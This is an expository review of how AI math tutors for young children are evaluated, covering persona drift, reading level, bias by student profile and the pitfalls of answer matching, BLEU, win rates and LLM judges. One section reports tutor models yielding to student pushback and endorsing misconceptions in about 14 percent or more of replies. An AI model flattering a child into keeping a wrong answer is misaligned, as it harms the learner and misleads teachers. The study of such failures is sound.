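In one example, a student must find how many votes party R lost an election by, given that R has 132,000 votes and party D's share of the total vote is 12 percentage points higher than R's. The student first mixed up the parties. After a question from the tutor, the student worked out that R had 44 percent and D had 56, that the total was 132,000 / 0.44 = 300,000 votes, and that the margin was 36,000. The instructions then told the tutor to give feedback and to model a formal algebraic method. DeepSeek-V3 praised the student, summarized the student's own steps and offered another problem. The original message also praised the student, but then called D's percentage x, solved x + (x − 12) = 100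 to get x = 56, and calculated the same margin.

The tutor clearly didn't follow its instructions, and a teacher who had planned the lesson around algebra would be right to complain. It is harder to say whether the student missed much. The student had already written 0.44T = 132,000, so the only new algebra was the equation for the percentages. In Shi and colleagues' shortened dialogue, the student states the 56 percent without deriving it. A good teacher might have asked where it came from and shown the equation only if the student couldn't say. Under KMP-Dialogue, that question would probably also count as avoiding the modelling.

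In another dialogue, a student understood how a word problem became x/6 + 7 = 19, and the tutor's instructions were to model the solution. DeepSeek-V3 suggested solving it together, named the first step (subtract 7 from both sides) and asked whether the student would like to try. This reply was judged a vague question and lost to the original message, which solved the equation for the student. DeepSeek-V3's reply would score better on MRBench because it withholds the answer and makes the next step clear, and a teacher working on TutorMoments might have called the original message over-scaffolding.

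KMP-Dialogue mostly tests whether a tutor can carry out a plan that someone else made. Teachers who write lesson plans need a tutor that can do this. To test whether the tutor can also choose suitable principles itself, an evaluator could run the same dialogues without naming a principle and have teachers who haven't seen the original instructions decide which principles suit each moment. A tutor that does well only when told what to do should be used only with a good plan.

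The persona can also conflict with what the child needs. Suppose a tutor's instructions require it to always teach through questions, and a child who has tried four times writes "i hate this". Another question would fit the persona, but the child probably needs to see a worked step. KMP-Dialogue isn't designed to test such conflicts, since the persona, the student and the principles come from the same plan.

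A developer should decide in advance which instruction takes priority when the persona conflicts with the child's learning. A sensible rule is that the persona determines how the tutor speaks (patiently, playfully, briefly), while the child's progress determines how much it explains. The tutor should never say something false to stay in character. The test set can then include a few dozen conflicts for which teachers have agreed on the right response, and a tutor fails those items if it stays in character when doing so hinders the child's learning.

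### Language for the child's grade

Telling a model the child's grade often isn't enough to make it write at that level. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) report that models told to answer for third graders write text that is too hard for them. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4's explanations averaged 18 words per sentence for elementary school and 20 for graduate school. Human tutors can evidently write simply for students, since Abdulsalam and Aroyehun found that even novices wrote about as readably as experts, while the models did not.

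Oh and colleagues trained six versions of GPT-4o mini, one for each level from grades 1–2 to adult. Compared with prompting alone, this raised the share of answers at the intended level by an average of 36 percentage points. They used the same seven readability formulas to select the training texts and to measure the result, which favors their method. However, scores on an eighth formula, which they had kept out of training, also improved. In surveys, 208 adults ranked the versions by difficulty, and their rankings mostly matched the intended order. No children took part, and the training subjects did not include mathematics.

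Readability formulas suit mathematics poorly. One of the seven, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula calculates a grade level from sentence length and syllables per word, so it doesn't measure how hard the ideas are. "Count the yellow bananas" has four words and seven syllables and gets a grade of 6.6. "What is the log of ten?" has six one-syllable words and gets −1.5, which is below kindergarten level, even though the question is about logarithms. The formula works better on longer passages, but it has the same limit there. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that simple sentences about organizational culture may still mean little to a young child.

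A formula is still an easy way to catch long sentences. To check the ideas, an evaluator needs a list of the words and methods the class has covered. A program can use the list to flag "denominator" in a second-grade session, but a teacher has to judge whether an explanation relies on something the children haven't learned.

### Adapting to a particular child

A tutor may receive a student's profile and not use it. Borchers and Shou (2025) tested for this in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* They took 75 moments from sessions in which students solved equations with an older, rule-based tutor while a parent helped. The full prompt listed the student's correct and wrong steps, the suggested next step, any hints, and the skills involved. The researchers removed one of these at a time and checked whether the replies of three now-outdated models changed.

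Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information gave a statistically significant result. Llama3-70B's replies changed when the wrong steps were removed. With 15 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would often produce one significant result.

But the study's test was too strict to show that the models ignored the students. It counted a change only if replies with and without the information differed more than randomly paired replies did, and most of the random pairs came from different moments. A fairer baseline is the difference between two replies to exactly the same prompt.

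With that baseline, an evaluator can change information in the child's profile as well as delete it. The child's message stays the same ("I got 2/5"), but in one profile the child has never seen equivalent fractions, and in the other the child uses them confidently. Teachers then judge whether the tutor's reply changed in the right direction.

*PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tutor to the student's personality instead. It picks one of the student's traits and a matching strategy, such as role-play for an outgoing student or a choice of tasks for a hesitant one. Four expert teachers read conversations about pictures and stories between tutors and simulated third graders. The teachers preferred this tutor to a plain one and to one given the same description of the student but no list of strategies, which suggests that the description alone was not enough for equally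 good adaptation.

This is weak evidence for adapting math tutoring to personality. The simulated students acted out the same description that the tutor received, which real children don't do, and the teachers rated qualities such as empathy and engagement, not learning. Rooein and colleagues also examined chats between a GPT-4o tutor and Italian high school students in language classes, and found that the tutor used the same question-answering approach whatever the student's personality. The child's recent work is a better starting point for adapting a K-8 math tutor, since Khan Academy's summary of right and wrong answers has at least improved how real students did on the next problem.

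### Keeping the persona in a long session

A tutor that keeps its persona in a single message can still lose it over an hour of conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models follow their initial instructions less closely as a conversation grows, perhaps because those instructions compete with more and more later text. It cites a finding of drift within eight rounds, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) explains that this result came from LLaMA-2-70B, a model now several generations old, talking to itself.

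The topic also affects how well a model stays in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three models moved from their default assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models drifted only slightly when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but much further when the user was working through emotional problems. Most math tutoring is probably closer to coding, but a session in which a child says "I'm stupid" may not be, so a persona test should include some upset children.

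Reading level can drift too. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) tested language tutors told to write for beginner, intermediate or advanced learners. Every model's messages slowly became harder to read, and the differences between the three levels shrank. A math tutor that starts at the right reading level for second graders could also become harder to read.

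*Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares a model with and without a persona, using the same user messages in long dialogues. An evaluator of a math tutor can adapt this by placing the same message from a child early in a recorded session and again 40 messages later. If the tutor's later reply resembles that of the model without a persona, the persona has faded.

### Encouragement that turns into agreement

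Developers usually want a children's tutor to be warm, but a warm tutor may agree with a child who is wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with 360 misconceptions in six subjects. A simulated student states the misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. The researchers scored only the tutor's second reply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both about a year old, each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14 percent of these replies. The examples in the table are illustrations for the child who wrote 2/5.

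| Kind of pressure | Example | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "My notes say you add the bottoms." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't say it's wrong, I tried so hard." | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| An advanced idea from another context | "But 2/5 is the mediant of 1/2 and 1/3." | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The third child is right that adding the tops and bottoms of two fractions gives the mediant, but the mediant isn't their sum. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to this kind of pressure 26 percent of the time. Few nine-year-olds will mention mediants, so the first two rows matter more for K-8.

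The true rates may be higher. When the researchers reread 98 replies on which two automatic judges had agreed, they found ten more in which the tutor had given in. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is above 20 percent. Smaller models may also be more easily influenced by what a student says. In *Check My Work?* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano rose or fell by up to 15 percent depending on whether the student mentioned a right or a wrong answer, while the accuracy of more capable models tended to change less.

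A blunt correction can discourage a child, and Kasneci and Kasneci don't penalize tact or hedging. A tutor could reply, "Your notes might be about multiplying. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" This spares the child's feelings and keeps the correction, whereas "You're right, that's another way to see it" leaves the mistake uncorrected.

### Children described differently

A profile that helps a tutor adapt can also lead it to teach some children worse. Human teachers have this problem too. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated writing feedback, cites research in which teachers overpraised minority students and withheld useful criticism because they feared appearing racist.

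A student's family income seems to affect language models' explanations more than race or gender does. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2025) analyzed over 17,000 explanations from nine models and found that they differed most, on average, by income and least by gender and race. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), all four models gave more complex explanations to students described as high-income, including on a set of math problems. On one set of harder problems, GPT-4o mini's explanations were 0.43 grade levels higher for high-income Indian students than for low-income ones. The gap is small, and the simpler explanation may be better, but family income doesn't show what a child can understand.

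*EduFair-Bench* compared how five tutors taught the same simulated student when the student was described differently, for example as "immigrant" or "native-born". In math, the teaching differed mainly in how often the tutors broke the problem into steps and gave a clear next action, while the tone of their corrections hardly varied. Across math, physics and chemistry, first language and immigration made more difference than gender or income. The math student was in ninth grade, just above K-8.

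For each question, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's and ranked the differences by size. W⁺ is the sum of the ranks where the first group did better, and W⁻ the sum where the second did. The gap is:

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

The value of r is 0 if neither group has an advantage and 1 if the first group always does better. The largest average in math was 0.17. These averages ignore the sign of r, so they don't show which group got the better teaching, and chance alone pushes them above zero. With the 272 math questions used for GPT-5 mini, even a perfectly fair tutor would average about 0.06.

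Leaving such facts out of the prompt is a sensible precaution but may not be enough, because a name alone produced gaps in some tests. An evaluator can check for unfairness with the same swapped profiles used to test adaptation. A change in family income shouldn't alter the reply beyond ordinary variation. If the child in the profile is still learning English, the tutor may reasonably use shorter sentences, but it should ask for just as much mathematical thinking.

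## Grading against a stored answer or reply

An evaluator can save a lot of work by storing a good answer or reply in advance and having a program or a judge compare the tutor's output with it. For 1/2 + 1/3, the stored answer, called a gold answer, is 5/6. For the tutor's next message to a child who wrote 2/5, the evaluator can store a reference reply, such as "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" All the common ways of making the comparison give low scores to some good answers and replies.

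### Matching a gold answer

Exact match checks whether the stored answer appears in the text in its stored form. It suits K-8 arithmetic because most problems have one correct value, but it rejects 10/12 when the stored answer is 5/6, and 0.50 when the stored answer is 0.5. Number extraction instead finds a number in the text and accepts any value close enough to the stored answer. Neither method can grade an explanation, and neither should grade a tutor's reply to an error. If a student says 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, the reply "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" fails because it doesn't contain 5/6, while "It's 5/6, copy that down" passes.

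Grading against stored answers tends to reject correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. In a test on factual questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that this method wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of acceptable answers was incomplete. A match was therefore much more reliable than a mismatch. In mathematics, a match is a little less reliable because a child can reach the right number by a faulty method.

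### One set of dialogues, three success rates

Experiment 3 of MisconceptDialogue shows how much the grading method can matter. Lee and colleagues had five small open-weight tutors teach GPT-5-mini, which played students with known misconceptions. Each tutor used five teaching strategies, such as analogy or questioning, on three types of misconception, with 30 dialogues per combination, or 2,250 in total. After up to five turns of tutoring, the student tried a new problem, and the researchers graded its response in three ways.

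| Method | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The gold answer appears as stored | 42.1% |
| Number extraction | The response gives a number close enough to the gold answer | 45.8% |
| LLM judge | The response shows that the student understands the idea, even if the arithmetic has a slip | 81.3% |

Suppose the new problem is 1/4 + 1/5, with 9/20 as the gold answer. A student who writes 0.45 fails exact match but passes a number extractor that can convert fractions. A student who writes "both need to be twentieths, so 5/20 + 4/20 = 10/20" fails both checks, but the judge should pass it because only the last addition is wrong. The judge should fail a student who writes "9/20, because you always add the bottoms to get the top", because that rule works only when both tops are 1. The two automatic methods would accept this answer.

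The judge passed 949 students whom exact match had failed, and failed 67 whom exact match had passed. Of the 949, 222 had given a number that the extractor accepted, so they had lost credit only for the form of their answer. The other 727 had not given such a number, and Lee and colleagues attribute their passes to the judge's acceptance of paraphrase and its credit for reasoning. Some of the problems seem to call for a conclusion in words, such as whether a function is continuous, and a number extractor would miss a correct one. The published counts don't separate students who got such a problem right from those who understood the method but got the wrong number.

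When GPT-5-mini answered the new problems without pretending to be confused, the judge passed 98.1 percent of its answers. Lee and colleagues report only the judge's pass rate for this condition, not the exact-match rate. If exact match had passed half of those answers, 42.1 percent would be close to the best score any tutor could get. An evaluator who plans to use exact match should first run it on answers known to be right and count how many it rejects.

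The grading method can also change which tutor looks better. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 43.1 percent by exact match, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B scored 44.4 percent. When graded by the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 led by 87.8 to 81.8 percent. The gap in exact match could be due to chance, but a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to prefer the stronger model.

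The most useful rate depends on the learning goal. An answer of 10/20 is wrong if the class is practicing accurate addition, but it is a good sign if the teacher wants to know whether the child has stopped adding denominators. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting at least two automatic measures and a human baseline, and reading the cases where the measures disagree.

### Four judges can agree and still be wrong

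Lee and colleagues had three more models judge the same 2,250 dialogues. The four judges, from three companies, gave success rates between 75.4 and 81.3 percent, so the high rate isn't due to one unusually lenient judge. On two samples of 100 dialogues, each judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in at least 90 percent of cases.

But Lee and colleagues told the annotators, like the judges, to assess conceptual understanding and not just the number. If this standard is too generous, both groups will be too generous in the same way. The information that judges receive also matters. When six models judged another set of dialogues with mismatched context, their average success rates ranged from 21 to 50 percent.

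The judges can also give credit for effort when the student hasn't understood. In one dialogue, a student applied the rule √a × √b = √(ab) to negative numbers, where it fails. GPT-5-mini passed the student for trying to compare two approaches, but the human annotators saw that the error was still there. That problem is well beyond K-8, but a child adding fractions could also write "I checked it two ways" after adding the denominators both times.

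Even a perfect judge could have assessed only what GPT-5-mini wrote, and that model could solve nearly all the problems from the start. A good answer may mean only that the model stopped playing a confused student. No real students took part, so the three success rates don't estimate how many children these tutors would help.

Giving the student a new problem was still a good choice. In one scenario, a runner who trains an hour on each of five days cuts 20 minutes from Thursday and adds 10 to Friday. In the two dialogues Lee and colleagues print, the simulated student found the correct total of 290 minutes during the tutoring and then failed the new problem. All five tutors failed in this scenario with every strategy. Exact match on the original problem would have counted both dialogues as successes.

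### Word overlap and similarity

Good tutor replies can have very different wording, so exact match is useless for comparing them with a reference. A common substitute is to count shared words. BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation, measures how many of a reply's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. A version that uses single words and pairs of neighboring words is:

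BLEU-2 = B × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and p₂ is the share of its word pairs that do. B penalizes short replies. It is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the reply. The table shows the scores of three replies to "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?"

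| Tutor's reply | Shared words | Shared pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draw both fractions. Which bar is longer?" | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| "2/5 is more than 1/2." | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.34 |
| "Is 2/5 more or less than 5/6?" | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0.85 |

The suggestion to draw the fractions is good teaching, but it scores zero. A false statement scores higher, and a question that gives away the answer scores highest.

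ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the reply, so it also depends on wording. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context, so "bigger" gets some credit when the reference has "more". But a reply whose words are close in meaning to those in the reference can still have a wrong number or the opposite conclusion.

*One Size doesn't Fit All* (2025), which describes a personalized math tutor, uses all three scores alongside an LLM judge. It states the assumption behind the scores, that a reply more similar to the reference is more likely to have the desired qualities. The evidence for this is poor. Maurya and colleagues cite work in which trivial replies such as "Hello" inflated scores of this kind. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023), a study of tutoring dialogues, both word overlap and BERTScore correlated poorly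 with human ratings.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. In a language-teaching test, *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) had models correct sentences that needed specialist vocabulary and scored the corrections with GLEU, a relative of BLEU. GPT-4o found only 2 of 19 specialist terms but scored 0.48 because it left most of the original wording alone. In a version that told the models the subject area, GPT-5 found 17 of 18 terms but scored only 0.19 because it rewrote the sentences. GPT-5's BERTScore was fairer, at 0.92, but the models' BERTScores were so close together that they hardly distinguished good corrections from poor ones.

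MathTutorBench still uses BLEU for one task, in which the model breaks a solution into guiding questions. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters all scored 0.29, although the share of word problems they solved ranged from 60 to 91 percent. The models may be equally good at asking questions, or BLEU may not detect differences between them. Macina and colleagues themselves describe such scores as noisy, because there is no single best teaching approach at any given turn.

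Similarity scores are more useful for noticing change. A developer who updates a tutor can send it the same 200 student messages as before and compare the new replies with the old ones. A sudden drop in similarity is a good reason to read the replies, but it doesn't show whether they have become better or worse.

### What a win rate means

A win rate measures how often a tutor's reply is judged better than the reference reply, so the tutor doesn't have to match the reference's wording. A tutor can win with a drawing even if the reference reply is a question. The meaning of a win rate depends on who wrote the reference and who compares the replies, so 64 percent against MathTutorBench's human teachers can't be compared with 64 percent against KMP-Dialogue's model-written replies.

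In KMP-Dialogue's overall verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, winning 87.1 percent of its comparisons. A win means that the judge preferred Claude's reply to the stored one, so the percentage doesn't measure how many of Claude's replies were good. Both replies in a pair could be excellent, or both could be poor.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was also tested as a tutor and won 58.5 percent of its comparisons with the references. It had written most of the material behind those references, so a result fairly near 50 percent is unsurprising. This result suggests that the references are about as good as the replies of a fast, inexpensive model from early 2025. A frontier model of late 2026 would probably win almost every comparison, and the benchmark could then no longer distinguish the best tutors from good ones.

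Using one model family for both jobs doesn't seem to have helped Gemini against its competitors, since Claude and DeepSeek beat the references far more often than Gemini did. The more serious danger is that the judge misses mistakes in the references because it would make the same ones. The grading instructions may increase this risk by describing each reference as "expert-crafted or high-quality".

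The instructions also tell the judge that ties should be rare and that one reply is probably better. Shi and colleagues wanted to bring out differences between models, but discouraging ties can turn trivial differences into wins. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the tutor's reply is clearly better 45 times, the reference is clearly better 15 times, and the two are equally good 40 times. With ties allowed, the tutor wins 45 percent. If the judge has to choose and slightly prefers the tutor's style in 30 of the 40 equal pairs, the tutor wins 75 percent with the same replies.

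Human graders mostly agreed with Gemini's verdicts, but they were PhD students in computer science, not teachers, and they compared replies with the same references Gemini used. Their agreement is good evidence that Gemini chose the reply an educated adult would usually choose, but it doesn't show that this reply would help a child.

### References that are too weak or too strong

The quality of the reference affects how well a win rate can rank tutors. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent for the others on 750 general requests, such as programming and creative writing. It compared each resulting ranking with one based on every possible pair of models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

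An opponent of middling strength worked best, with a tau of up to 0.96. The strongest model in the set, o3, worked worst, with a tau of 0.82. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests didn't show which of the other models was better. The choice of opponent affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

KMP-Dialogue has the opposite problem, because its references are too easy to beat. Claude failed to win 12.9 percent of its comparisons and DeepSeek failed to win 15.4 percent, so at most 28.3 percent of the test items can have produced a win for one tutor and not the other. On the rest, the results don't show which tutor replied better.

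Evaluators therefore need large test sets. Suppose one tutor is better in 55 percent of the cases where two tutors get different verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 such cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the opponent, the verdicts differed on only 45 percent of items, so the test would need about 1,370 items. A school choosing between two or three tutors would do better to compare them directly, without a reference, as the researchers advise.

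### A right answer with a faulty argument

In one KMP-Bench dialogue, the student has to find the largest digit A for which dividing the three-digit number A74 by 5 gives a two-digit quotient and a remainder of 4. The tutor's instructions are to demonstrate the solution.

DeepSeek-V3 correctly writes that every number of the form A74 satisfies the remainder condition, and it suggests 474. It then calculates 474 ÷ 5 = 94.8 and treats the non-whole result as an error, although any number that leaves a remainder of 4 gives a non-whole result. After several attempts to correct itself, its final answer to the student is that no such digit exists.

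The reference reply gives the right digit, 4. It uses the largest two-digit quotient, 99, to calculate 5 × 99 + 4 = 499, then takes A to be 4 because 499 begins with 4. But 499 can't be A74 because it doesn't end in 74, and the reply doesn't show that 474 meets the conditions.

A sound argument is no longer:

1. Any number of hundreds is divisible by 5, and 74 = 5 × 14 + 4, so every number ending in 74 leaves a remainder of 4.
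2. The largest number with a two-digit quotient and a remainder of 4 is 5 × 99 + 4 = 499.
3. The largest number ending in 74 that doesn't exceed 499 is 474, so A is 4. As a check, 474 = 5 × 94 + 4.

The difference matters when the problem changes. Suppose A74 must be divisible by 3, again with a two-digit quotient. A student who copies the reference's method would calculate 3 × 99 = 297 and answer 2, but 274 isn't divisible by 3. The correct digit is 1, because 174 = 3 × 58 and the next multiple of 3 of this form, 474, has a three-digit quotient.

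DeepSeek-V3 deserved to lose this comparison because it told a student that a solvable problem had no solution. But Shi and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3's true statement about the remainder among its errors and call the reference "mathematically correct". Exact match would pass the reference too, because its final digit is right. A tutor that gave the sound argument might beat or lose to the reference, depending on whether the judge noticed the gap in the reference's argument.

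A capable judge model doesn't reliably make up for a bad reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told language models to grade against them. The models often ignored the reference and relied on their prior knowledge, even when given instructions meant to prevent this. Such a judge might accept a good reply despite a bad reference, but it might also reject a correct reference when its own knowledge is wrong.

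### A reference that solves the problem for the child

The dialogue about x/6 + 7 = 19, in which DeepSeek-V3 lost because it invited the student to try the first step, raises a different problem. The reference reply is mathematically sound and demonstrates the solution, as instructed. It subtracts 7 from both sides to get x/6 = 12, multiplies by 6 to get x = 72, and asks the student only for the final calculation, 6 × 72 + 7.

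A test for over-scaffolding could easily reverse this result. TutorMoments counts a demonstration as ordinary scaffolding, so the reference wouldn't fail just for showing a method. But Zhang and colleagues describe signs of over-scaffolding that include helping before students have shown what they can do and giving away key steps. This student hasn't yet tried to solve the equation, and the reference supplies both steps. The reference would probably count as over-scaffolding and so get no credit for scaffolding either. Teachers might still approve of it if they knew the student had never seen a two-step equation.

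The reference reply would also score low on the five-point scale in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), which a judge can apply without a reference. A long explanation that contains the answer and adds a token question gets a 2. DeepSeek-V3's reply, which mixes a hint with an invitation, would probably get a 3. The top score goes to a precise question that leaves all the thinking to the student.

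That scale is also biased, because a demonstration can't score well on it even in a lesson where the teacher wants one. Graders can't score either reply fairly until someone decides whether the student needs a demonstration.

### Using references more safely

References are still useful. A program can check thousands of final answers against a key at almost no cost, and it will apply the same rule next year, when the current judge model may no longer be available. A reference reply gives a judge something definite to compare with, whereas a judge who rates a reply on its own has to decide what "4 out of 5" means. A stored solution can also help a small judge model grade answers to problems it can't reliably solve.

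For final answers, the main fix is to accept every equivalent form and send the remaining mismatches to a person or a stronger judge. A judge can also solve the problem itself and use its answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made judges better at catching wrong answers when they had solved the problem correctly, but when they hadn't, they graded worse and penalized correct work. The method is reasonable for K-8 problems that a strong model almost always solves, but a checked answer key is safer.

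Grading a tutor's reply requires several reference replies, because there is more than one good way to respond to a child. For the child who wrote 2/5, an evaluator could store a question about how the child got the 5, a comparison with 1/2, a drawing task, and a worked step in case the child has already tried several times. A tutor passes if its reply is at least as good as one of the references that fit the child's situation. Ties should count as passes because the references are examples of good teaching.

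Someone who knows the mathematics and the age group should read each finished reference. KMP-Bench's checks could easily miss the error in the A74 reply, because the models that screened follow-up questions compared only answers and the human checkers saw only the dialogue plans. A teacher could test the method in each reply by changing the numbers, as with divisibility by 3. At five minutes each, checking 200 finished replies would take about 17 hours.

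When good replies vary too much to list, the evaluator can grade against criteria instead of a reference reply. For A74, a grader could check whether the reply shows that 474 leaves a remainder of 4, explains why 574 is too large, and makes no false statement. The sound argument meets all three criteria, but the reference fails the first. Before using the criteria, the evaluator can test them on both replies and on a few deliberately bad replies, such as a friendly message that treats 499 as a number ending in 74. If a bad reply passes, the criteria or the grader needs fixing.

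## Grading with a language model or a trained classifier

If two teachers each rate 1,000 replies at two minutes per reply, they need about 67 hours in total. A program can grade the same replies in minutes, so a developer can test every new version of a tutor. Some programs are LLM judges, which are general language models given written grading instructions. Others are trained classifiers, which are usually small models trained on replies that people have labeled. Both kinds can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so a developer needs evidence that the program's grades match those of good teachers.

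### How to build a grader

The instructions for an LLM judge usually include the conversation, the tutor's reply, the definition of a criterion and the permitted labels. When Maurya and colleagues tested a judge on MRBench, they had the model write one sentence of feedback and then a score from 1 to 3. An evaluator can set up such a judge in an afternoon and change a criterion by editing a sentence.

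A classifier takes more work. In *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe building several. They joined each conversation and tutor reply into one text. They then replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each of three labels, and trained the model on 2,067 labeled replies. One model largely memorized its training examples, reaching a macro F1 of 1.0 on them but only 0.63 on 409 other replies.

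Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers reported results from whichever stage of training did best on those 409 replies. At judging whether a tutor had located a mistake, their best model scored 0.68 on their own test replies, but the contest entry they based on it scored 0.48 on the official test. The final test of a grader should use replies that played no part in building or choosing it.

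### The BEA 2025 shared task

A workshop on language technology in education held that contest, the BEA 2025 shared task, for programs that grade AI tutors. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which more than 50 teams entered. Teams received 300 conversations from MathDial and Bridge, with 2,476 labeled tutor replies. Their programs then had to label 1,547 replies to another 191 conversations.

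Four of the five tracks used MRBench's labels ("yes", "to some extent" and "no") for mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. In the fifth, programs had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply.

Agreement between the human annotators was about 0.65, measured by kappa. Kochmar and colleagues report this figure for 200 conversations, but Maurya and colleagues report the same value for a pilot with only eight conversations, so it may be based on little data. In a separate check, six organizers labeled the same 83 replies and reached a kappa of 0.64.

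*AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) later tested three more graders on the contest's test replies. Two were LLM judges, GPT-5 and Prometheus 2 (an open model trained to grade text). The third was LoMTL, the paper's own classifier, which has only 2 billion parameters. The table gives each grader's macro F1 on the three labels.

| Dimension | Always "yes" | Prometheus 2 | GPT-5 | LoMTL | Best contest entry |
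|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Mistake location | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Guidance | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Actionability | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

No grader was best at everything. GPT-5 beat every contest entry on guidance but was only 67 percent accurate on mistake identification, where a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 74 percent of the time. A developer could reasonably use one grader for guidance and another for mistake identification.

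Much of the difficulty comes from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organizers merged it with "yes", the best scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92. So these graders are better at identifying replies that fail completely than at separating fair replies from good ones.

The contest also can't show how well a grader would handle a new tutor, because the same nine tutors wrote the training and test replies. Their styles are easy to recognize, and programs in the fifth track identified individual tutors 61 to 80 percent of the time on average, compared with about 12 percent for always naming the same tutor. In the data that Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on, 234 of GPT-4's 250 replies were labeled "yes" for mistake identification, so a program that recognized GPT-4's style could usually get the label right without checking the mathematics.

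The programs' grades differed from the human labels on 18 percent of Phi-3's replies and 20 percent of GPT-4's, but on 37 percent of the expert teachers' and 42 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. Some of the replies that every team graded correctly explicitly pointed out the mistake. A question like "How did you get the 5?" is probably harder to grade, which would put a tutor that teaches like an expert at a disadvantage.

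### Prometheus 2 and newer judges

Prometheus 2 had done even worse in Maurya and colleagues' original test on MRBench. They calculated the correlation between its scores and the human ratings for each of nine tutors on each of eight dimensions. Of the 72 correlations, 54 were negative, and the lowest was −0.72. Human-likeness was the only dimension on which all the correlations were positive, and none of those exceeded 0.18. They concluded that Prometheus 2 was unreliable for judging teaching quality.

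Random guessing would produce correlations near zero, so the strongly negative ones need another explanation. For most dimensions, the instructions made 1 the best score and 3 the worst, and the model may have reversed some of its scores by treating higher as better. Correcting the reversal wouldn't make it a good judge, because many of the correlations were close to zero and would stay there. Naeem and colleagues' results also suggest a weak judge, one that does better than always answering "yes" but worse than the alternatives.

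*GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 combinations of open models and training methods on the contest's development data. The best macro F1 for mistake identification was 0.77, from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which had scored 0.30 before artificial training examples were added. Among the earlier results it lists for judges given only instructions and examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on mistake location (0.68) and guidance (0.67). These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which come from the test data.

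Letting a grader reason before it answers doesn't always help. The trained version of Qwen3-14B scored 0.72 on mistake identification with its reasoning mode off, but only 0.22 with it on. In reasoning mode, it wrote solutions to math problems instead of labels for the tutor's reply. Evaluators should therefore test a grader with the same settings they will use in the actual evaluation.

These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better judges. A developer who wants to use one as a judge can test it first on the contest's public data, then on replies from their own tutor.

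### When 90 percent agreement means nothing

Suppose people call 90 of 100 replies good and 10 bad. Judge A calls all 100 good. Judge B finds most of the bad replies but also rejects a few good ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies it calls good | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Bad replies it calls bad | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 77.2% |
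| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Judge A's kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Judge A is useless for finding bad replies, although it agrees with people as often as Judge B does.

*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, is a less extreme case. Its best judge agreed with human raters on 91.1 percent of verdicts and had a kappa of 0.746, which together mean that chance alone would have produced about 65 percent agreement.

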